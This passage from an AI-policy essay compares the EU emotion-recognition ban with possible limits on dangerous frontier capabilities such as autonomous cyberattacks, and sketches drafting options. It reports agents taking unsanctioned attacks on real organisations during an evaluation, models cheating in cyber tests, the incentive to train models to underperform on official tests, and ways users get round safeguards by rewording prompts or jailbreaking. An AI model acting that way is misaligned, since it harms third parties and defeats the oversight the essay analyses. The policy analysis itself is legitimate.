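The Commission relaxes this standard for prohibitions tied to a very specific purpose, including the emotion ban. Providers may then have to rely mainly on instructions, terms of use and, where appropriate, some monitoring for misuse. The reason is that an assistant often can't tell whether a question about someone's emotions comes from a game studio, which may ask it, or from an employer, which may not.

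That excuse is weaker when the user reveals the setting. A manager who types "Is my employee angry in this call?" has given the assistant enough information to refuse, and an authority could reasonably expect the developer to train it to refuse. The manager could easily avoid this safeguard by leaving out the word "employee". The safeguard might also stop a deaf worker from finding out how a colleague sounded, a use the Commission allows.

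The developer must also act if it learns of misuse. It may notice misuse on its own platform, but not if the call centre downloads the model and runs it on the call centre's servers. If the call centre builds its own mood-scoring tool this way, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer.

| What happens | Developer of the model | Software firm | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager questions the developer's own assistant about an agent's voice | Probably not liable if it excludes this use and acts on misuse | Not involved | Liable |
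| A manager asks the same question in a general meeting assistant | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, on the same conditions | Liable |
| The meeting assistant has a "team mood" panel based on voices | Probably not liable if it only supplied the model | Liable | Liable if it uses the panel |
| The assistant mentions an agent's frustration unasked | Probably not liable | Unclear | Unclear |
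| The call centre builds a mood scorer on a downloaded model | Probably not liable | Not involved | Liable as provider and deployer |

A single recording could also involve two regulators, because the AI Office generally supervises a developer that runs its own assistant, while the Portuguese authority supervises the call centre. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Portuguese authority can ask the AI Office to investigate the assistant's provider, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

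### Horiuchi's alternative: regulate the attribution

A manager who can't legally ask an AI assistant to read emotions from an agent's voice can paste the agent's chat messages into the same assistant. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) proposes rules that would treat both requests alike, because they would apply whenever technology attributes a mental state to a person, whatever data it uses.

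Horiuchi starts with two cases in which an employer receives a score that marks a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes from brain signals recorded by a wearable device in the first case, and from the applicant's writing and old posts in the second. Everything else is the same, including the accuracy range and the employer's decision, yet a law about brain data would cover only the first applicant.

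Horiuchi's rules would apply when three conditions hold:

- Software produces or shapes a score, label, alert or other representation, or someone has set it up to do so.
- Someone presents or treats the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
- The result relates to somebody whom it identifies or could reasonably identify.

Horiuchi says that a model capable of inferring moods would fall under the rules only once somebody configured or used it to do so. A vendor couldn't avoid the rules by calling its score "engagement" if customers used it to measure feelings. A heart-rate reading would not be covered until software used it to make a claim about anxiety.

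The rules would apply to an attribution of emotion whether or not it is true, and they would not certify it as true. This answers the worry that regulating emotion recognition lends it scientific credibility, since a regulator could apply the rules to an emotion score and still reject the score as worthless.

The duties would build up over three stages. The first covers the inputs and how a system obtains them, so a chatbot designed to draw out revealing answers would fall under the rules before it produced any profile. The second begins once an attribution exists and covers storing it or passing it on. The third covers using it, for instance in a promotion decision. Compliance at a later stage would not make up for an earlier breach, so an employee's consent to the use of a score would not excuse collecting the data secretly.

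Seven questions then decide how strict the duties are:

| Level | When it applies | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher level applies, as with a mood diary that stays on its user's phone | A plain account of the tool's limits, notice, easy deletion |
| Tier 2 | Invasive or closely body-integrated technology, continuous monitoring, disclosure of a core attribute, or a person who is vulnerable through age, health or dependence on an institution | Stronger validation, renewable permission, a way to correct results |
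| Tier 3 | A major decision about work, education, credit or similar; a heavy penalty for refusing; or a foreseeable, serious error that is hard to reverse | Validation for the actual use, independent review, a way to contest the result |
| Presumptive prohibition | Certain systems that intervene without consent, or secret or coercive inference of a core attribute for a major decision or for manipulation | Forbidden unless a narrow legal exception applies |

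A "core attribute" is something like mental health, religious commitment or intention, not a momentary reaction. The interventions in the last row are "closed loops", in which software acts on its own reading of a person without an independent human decision, for instance by changing electrical stimulation of the brain.

Both versions of the applicant's score fall into Tier 3. Horiuchi changes the brain-signal version in three ways to show where the source still matters. If the device is invasive, the employer needs safeguards for the body and for removing the device. If it is closely integrated with the body, the person needs maintenance, control and a safe way to stop using it. If it can act on its own readings, it needs an emergency stop and independent safety tests.

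These rules would be more lenient than the EU ban if applied to the Lisbon call centre. A manager who disciplined an agent because an AI assistant detected annoyance in the agent's voice would be in Tier 3. The manager would have to validate the method and let the agent contest the result, but the presumptive prohibition would not apply, even if this were done secretly, because annoyance is only a momentary reaction. The prohibition would apply if the manager secretly used an inference of depression to dismiss somebody.

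Horiuchi intends the scheme as a minimum that leaves stricter laws in place. Replacing Article 5(1)(f) with it would weaken the protection of workers' everyday moods, but adding it alongside the article would extend the rules to written messages and much profiling outside work and education.

The developer of a general-purpose model would not have to validate every use that others make of it. The developer would have greater duties if it marketed emotion recognition, knew of a specific foreseeable deployment or controlled an important safeguard. A company that runs its own assistant controls the assistant's refusals and filters, so it could not rely on its terms of use alone.

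### The case for rules about data

Rules tied to a kind of data are clear. An inspector can usually tell whether a device measures brain activity or a camera films faces, and a company can know before launch which rules apply. Horiuchi points to California's privacy law, which has treated measurements of the nervous system as sensitive since a 2024 amendment. The law's definition of neural data expressly excludes information inferred from other sources.

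Data from the body can also be especially intrusive. A worker can reread a message before she sends it, but she has much less control over her voice, and almost none over her pulse or brain signals. Some devices are hard to take off, and some can act on the body as well as measure it.

Such rules also don't restrict ordinary communication. People often ask what somebody meant by a curt email, and many now ask an assistant. If an employee asks whether her boss's reply sounds angry, the answer links a feeling to an identifiable person, so Horiuchi's rules could well apply. Those rules would probably impose only light duties, but a ban with the same trigger would make the question illegal. AB 1883, California's source-neutral ban, avoids most of this problem by covering only employers' surveillance tools.

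General assistants weaken the argument from clarity. When one model processes sound, pictures and text together, neither the manager nor an inspector can easily tell whether it described an agent as "frustrated" because of her tone or her words. To find out, an inspector would have to test the model with the same words in different voices, whereas under a source-neutral rule the inspector would only need to read the model's answer.

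The argument from intrusiveness is stronger, but it doesn't show that text is harmless. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is too weak to judge an individual fairly, but an employer sorting thousands of applicants might still use the estimates. The evidence on emotions also doesn't show that voices are generally more revealing than words.

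A law can therefore reasonably add duties for some kinds of data, as Horiuchi does for implants, but the kind of data is a poor reason to exempt an employer who draws the same conclusion from text. A source-neutral rule would make more work for regulators, who would have to judge what counts as a "substantial disadvantage" or a "core attribute". Horiuchi describes these thresholds as provisional and untested.

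### The EU's newer kind of ban

The EU took a different approach to general-purpose systems when it banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. They weren't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council and Parliament both added such bans to their negotiating positions in March 2026.

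Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 inserts two points into Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, such as for police investigations or for testing whether a system complies.

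The new paragraph 1a then limits each company's liability. A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate such material.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or functions make this "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

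A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A user who deliberately gets around good safeguards to do so is liable, but someone who gets a prohibited image by accident is not, and neither is a company that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertising.

Recital 12 says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video or audio. A company may therefore build a powerful image generator, but it must have adequate safeguards before release. Examples include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

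Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have no general exemption. Before release, they must take the same kind of care as other developers, including against foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. After release, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires providers to respond to reported misuse, but their corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how they distribute the system. A company that offers its model through a website can watch for abuse and block users, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can do little beyond fixing the next version.

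The distinction between an easy trick and a "significant technical modification" will matter a great deal for open models. If users can switch off a filter by deleting one line of a settings file, the developer should probably have foreseen it. If they have to retrain the model on thousands of new images, the developer has a much better defence. The regulation doesn't specify where between these two cases a change becomes significant.

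EDRi agrees that the harms are severe but argues that bypassing the Article 112 review meant too little public consultation, particularly with affected communities.

It also warns that companies may block too much, including consensual adult material and information about sexual health. It argues that a provider shouldn't be liable merely because somebody can "jailbreak" a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). The final text partly addresses this concern, because one successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate. But a prompt is not a technical modification, so a provider that ignores a well-known jailbreak could be liable.

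### Rewriting the emotion ban

If lawmakers rewrote Article 5(1)(f) along these lines, a provider would break the ban by releasing a system that is intended to infer emotions at work or in education, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks adequate safeguards. Employers and schools would break it only by using a system to infer emotions in those settings. This assumes that the ban stays limited to biometric data and keeps its medical and safety exceptions.

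Most importantly, the new wording would place a binding duty on providers of general assistants, who could no longer rely mainly on their terms of use. It would also settle the dispute over footnote 152, because the ability to infer emotions would matter only where safeguards were inadequate. Vendors could no longer defend a mood panel as a secondary function.

Authorities could also test compliance without finding an employer. Suppose an inspector sends an assistant 1,000 recordings, asks about "my employee's" mood in each, and gets 20 answers. She then removes the word "employee" and gets 900. This would show that the provider has a safeguard and that a manager can easily get around it.

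Those 900 answers also show the main weakness of the rewritten ban. A filter can usually recognise a sexual image from the image alone, but it can't determine from a voice whether the speaker is an employee, a customer or a friend. To prevent the prohibited use reliably, a provider might have to block emotion inference for everyone. That would take a lawful tool away from game studios and from autistic people who use it in private life.

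Consent to an intimate image can't be seen either, so under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, systems intended for such images are expected to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. An emotion recognition service could similarly ask its customers to prove that they don't use it on staff. That is realistic for a specialised product with a few hundred business customers, but much less so for an assistant with millions of users.

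Removing the ability itself would also be harder. A developer can keep sexual images out of its training data and still have a useful image generator. But people express feelings in almost everything they say and write, so a model that couldn't recognise those feelings would be bad at conversation.

Workers would also lose some protection against their employers. The present ban on use does not expressly require any particular purpose, so it may cover an employer whose software infers emotions without being asked to. Under the rewritten version, the employer could say that it only wanted meeting summaries.

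| Case | Present ban, on the Commission's reading | Rewritten ban |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells an anger detector to a call centre, which uses it on staff | Both break the ban | Both break the ban |
| A general assistant tells a manager how an agent sounds | The employer breaks the ban; the provider probably doesn't | The employer breaks the ban; so does the provider if its safeguards are inadequate |
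| An assistant mentions an agent's frustration unasked | Unclear | The employer doesn't break the ban; the provider might |
| An employer retrains an open model to stop it refusing | The employer breaks the ban | The employer breaks the ban; the developer probably doesn't |
| An autistic person asks how a friend sounds | Lawful | Lawful, but the provider may block it |

A narrower safeguard would avoid some of the overblocking. Many providers sell separate licences to businesses and schools, whose users are mostly at work or in education. A provider could turn off emotion inference from voices and faces by default on those licences and leave it on for private accounts. An employer with a medical or safety reason could ask the provider to turn it back on, and a game studio could do the same for its players. A manager could still use her private account, but she would have to work outside her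 employer's software.

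## Do these lessons carry over to dangerous frontier capabilities?

The EU, California and New York have each defined which abilities of the most advanced AI models they consider dangerous, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without human help. They use those definitions to decide what developers must assess, report and guard against. None of the three bans companies outright from building a model with such an ability.

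### Definitions that trigger duties

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The experts who chaired work on its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign up must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is too high, they add safeguards and reassess it until it is acceptable.

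Such a commitment could stop a release, because a developer that never reduced the risk to an acceptable level would break it by going ahead. But developers largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

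Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
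- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls "expert-level assistance" a relatively high standard. The damage threshold is also high. A model that could break into a hospital's network unaided would meet the definition only if a single incident could plausibly cause enough harm to reach that threshold. Espionage would be hard to classify because stolen secrets have no obvious price.

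New York leaves the more precise thresholds to the companies. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer breaks its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York can therefore enforce a company's promise not to release a dangerous model, but only until the company withdraws that promise.

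The companies' own thresholds describe abilities more directly. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, doesn't require an estimate of deaths or financial damage. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

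But reaching the threshold doesn't keep a model off the market. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November 2026 and launched it anyway, with tighter safeguards and a more permissive version for vetted security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also tied stricter safeguards to levels of ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

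### Two release bans that didn't last

Both state legislatures first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that included a similar ban on deployment. It set the threshold for such harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version replaced the whole text and, as Cooley notes, relies on transparency and reporting instead of restricting deployment.

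The governor who signed AB 1883, California's ban on inferring employees' emotions, had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing dangerous models. SB 1047 could have kept a developer's main product off the market, a much larger loss than removing a feature from employers' software, as AB 1883 does.

New York's final law still contains one prohibition. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is a registration requirement, which lawmakers could turn into a licence by adding safety conditions.

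### Proposals for outright limits

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and backed by more than 200 prominent people, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement.

The call has no fixed list of restrictions, but its organisers' examples include bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and mass surveillance, and limits on what companies may build or release, such as AI that can copy itself without permission or agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

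The emotion ban is a much better model for bans on uses than for bans on capabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, people generally describe red lines as "specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross", but Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices rather than systems. It bans social scoring in much the same way as emotion recognition. It has no equivalent ban on AI that can copy itself, which may be dangerous before anybody chooses a use for it.

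The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, targets a capability. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, but it has no legal force. The definition also creates a practical problem for lawmakers, because a developer could confirm that a model met it only after building the model.

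In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that mostly avoids this problem. It would limit the computing power developers may use for training, track AI chips and forbid some kinds of research. Inspectors can count chips before a model exists. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers tend to need less of it over time to get the same result.

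A less drastic US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let developers deploy the most advanced systems only if they take part in a federal testing programme. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025.

### Tests can prove an ability but not rule it out

The emotion ban doesn't depend on testing how well a system recognizes emotions. Such a test would be hard to score because nobody has a definitive record of what people feel. A model's ability to break into a network is easier to test, since testers can check whether it took control of the target.

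The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wanted to know whether a model could find its own way into a network whose designers had planned for attacks and had not deliberately left an opening. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do but doesn't show how the public version behaves.

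A model's success on a test is good evidence that it has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate under those conditions is very probably above 78%. A model that failed all 12 could still succeed up to about 22% of the time. (Both figures are 95% confidence limits and assume independent runs.) At a 22% success rate, an attacker would need four or five attempts on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs typically cost about $168, so the cost of a few failed attempts need not deter an attacker.

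A developer can also get a reassuring result by testing less thoroughly. Thesis9 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* says that the institute found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and that raising the limit on computation changes how capable an agent appears. A law based on test results would therefore have to specify how thorough the testing must be, as well as the score.

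The choice of test matters just as much. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the same model a different set of challenges. The model solved 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to respond, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably argue that nobody has yet shown that either model can break into a well-defended network.

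Lawmakers would also struggle to keep a test current. According to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a later network, Zero Energy, from 10 to 13 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Models solved it the first time the institute used it.

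The institute's forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat that trend. The EU institutions took 32 months to agree on the scope of the emotion ban. If task length doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

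### Harm can begin in the laboratory

A model that scores recorded voices in a laboratory does not harm workers, so the AI Act's exemption for research before release takes little protection away from them.

Testing a model's cyber abilities can itself be dangerous. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack in that incident. Before a model is released, thieves could also steal it or an employee could misuse it. New York's law partly addresses these dangers by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

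Damage from dangerous frontier capabilities is also harder to undo. An employer can delete emotion scores and reconsider a promotion it refused because of them, though it can't undo the stress of being monitored. An order to stop was still useful after Budapest Bank had analysed voices for more than three years. Once strangers have downloaded a model, its developer can't get it back, and no later order will stop all of them from using it.

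Fines after the event are therefore a weaker remedy, and in New York they are also smaller. For a first violation, a developer with revenue just above $500 million risks a fine of about $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. If the same company broke the EU's emotion ban, it could be fined up to €35 million.

### The same act, with and without permission

The emotion ban can separate most harmful uses from harmless ones by setting. That is much harder with break-ins.

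Security specialists and criminals often look for the same flaws in the same networks, and the main difference is whether the owner has agreed. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a warning from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that AI that finds weaknesses efficiently helps software developers but also lets attackers exploit those weaknesses faster. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says AI could help defenders strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response to them.

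Most countries already outlaw breaking into computers without permission, so a ban on using AI to do it would add little. The ban on emotion recognition, by contrast, outlawed something employers could often do legally.

Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to break into networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, this ability increasingly appears as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. Developers would also struggle to stop general assistants recognising emotions, but society can tolerate that ability as long as employers don't use it on staff. A widely available ability to break into networks is much harder to tolerate if even a small group would misuse it.

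### Fast spread, few developers

How long a limit on today's leading companies would help depends on how quickly others catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a rough equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The institute warns that the estimate can't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps in ability that came later.

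A law that covers only the largest developers could miss a dangerous model from a smaller company. *California SB 53* (2025) says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose a significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Many emotion recognition vendors are also small, but their products can harm only the people they are used on.

Complaints are even less useful against dangerous capabilities than against emotion recognition. A call-centre agent can complain if she finds out that software is scoring her voice, but nobody knows who the victims of a cyberattack will be before it happens. That leaves people inside the company to report problems, and SB 53 extends protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports,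 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its prediction is plausible, since press reports led the Italian authority to Myndoor.

Regulators do have one large advantage here, because only a few companies train the most advanced models and everyone knows who they are. An authority could inspect all of these companies every year, whereas it could never inspect every call centre in Europe. It would lose much of that advantage once a developer released a comparable open model.

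### Four drafts of one ban

Suppose a legislature wants to ban AI that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. It could write the ban in at least four ways:

- By purpose: no one may supply an AI system intended for breaking into networks without their owners' permission.
- By setting of use: no one may use AI to break into a network unless its owner has agreed to a security test.
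- By measured ability: no one may possess or release a model that, with its safeguards off and no human help, takes over an official test network at least once in 12 attempts.
- By missing safeguards: no one may release a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly break into such networks and lacks adequate safeguards.

The table shows how each draft would treat security work by defenders, the release of an open-weight model, and a developer's use of a model before release.

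| Draft | Defensive security work | Open-weight release | Internal use before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allowed | Allowed unless the developer intends the model for break-ins | Not covered |
| Setting of use | Allowed with the owner's permission | Allowed; only later misuse is illegal | Covers deliberate break-ins, but perhaps not an agent that acts on its own |
| Measured ability | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden above the threshold | Forbidden above the threshold |
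| Missing safeguards | Allowed, for instance through vetted access | Forbidden if users can easily remove the safeguards | Not covered |

The draft based on purpose would cover a tool that a criminal advertised for break-ins, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells for general use. Vendors of emotion recognition have to tell employers what their software does to sell it, while a developer of a general model can make plenty of money without mentioning break-ins.

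The draft based on setting is the closest to the emotion ban. It protects defenders well, since security firms already get permission before they test a client's network. But it relies on criminals obeying it. It also leaves unclear who "used" the AI if an agent attacks a real company during a test its operators thought was contained.

Only the draft based on measured ability fully covers the laboratory. If Zero Energy had been the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra illegal a few months later. OpenAI could have been sure it was breaking the law only after training and testing GPT-6 Astra. Such a rule would give developers a reason to test less rigorously, or to train models to do badly on the official network. Because the ability comes with general programming skill, a strict threshold could also stop a developer from improving its models for ordinary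 programming.

A better rule would make a high score trigger duties instead of counting as an immediate violation. The developer would have to secure the model, tell the regulator and let outsiders test it before anyone used it widely. OpenAI's thresholds and New York's frameworks already work roughly like this, but the companies set the thresholds themselves. Under this rule, a public authority would set them, and it could change the test without new legislation.

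The draft based on safeguards would let OpenAI keep selling GPT-6.2 Astra if its protections were good enough, and let approved defenders use a less restricted version. Someone would still have to decide what is good enough. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems". If no safeguard withstood such techniques, the draft would in effect ban release.

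Open-weight models are the hardest case for this draft. The institute found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. Under the EU's new ban on AI-generated sexual material, a provider doesn't have to prevent misuse that requires a "significant technical modification". A cyber ban with the same wording might excuse a developer whose model became dangerous after somebody retrained it. That would be a serious gap, because one skilled group could do the retraining once and share the result with everyone.

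If legislators removed that excuse, they would come close to banning the open release of any model with this ability. Supporters of open models would object that small companies and independent researchers would lose a free defensive tool and have to depend on a few large suppliers. I think that would do real harm, but less than permanently giving every attacker the same tool.

The most defensible law would combine the third and fourth drafts. It would require adequate safeguards before release and impose duties inside the laboratory once a dangerous ability is measured. It would also have to omit the research exemption that makes the AI Act's emotion ban easier for developers to accept.

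### How far the precedent goes

The politics of the emotion ban offer some encouragement to people who want limits on dangerous AI. EU legislators outlawed a product that companies were already selling, without waiting for figures on how many workers it had harmed. The ban survived the 2026 revision, which was meant to make compliance easier for businesses but also added two prohibitions. The EU justified the additions partly by citing changes in technology and society since it adopted the Act. Legislators can therefore start with a short list of prohibitions, keep it through a deregulatory revision and extend it when a new danger appears.

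Legislators also went beyond regulating a use when they included the safeguards test in those two additions. A ban on releasing models with dangerous cyber abilities could use the same structure.

But the emotion ban was a relatively small burden, because most vendors could keep selling their software to other customers and most employers could manage without it. A company that couldn't release its best model would have much more to lose, as would a country that feared its rivals would release theirs. What happened to SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act is better evidence of how governments respond to the prospect of such losses.

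The precedent is most misleading about when a ban should start to apply. The emotion recognition ban allows development, which can work because the harm depends on what employers and schools do later. A cyber law with the same structure would let developers create a dangerous capability, run it internally and risk its theft without breaking the ban. Legislators could believe they had banned the capability when they had only regulated what customers do with it.

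Governments may also want to keep a banned capability for themselves. The EU kept emotion recognition legal for police and border authorities, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An exemption for intelligence agencies would weaken a ban on cyber capabilities more than the police exemption weakens the emotion recognition ban. A police force's emotion detector mainly harms the people the police use it on, but someone who stole an agency's cyber model could use it against networks anywhere.
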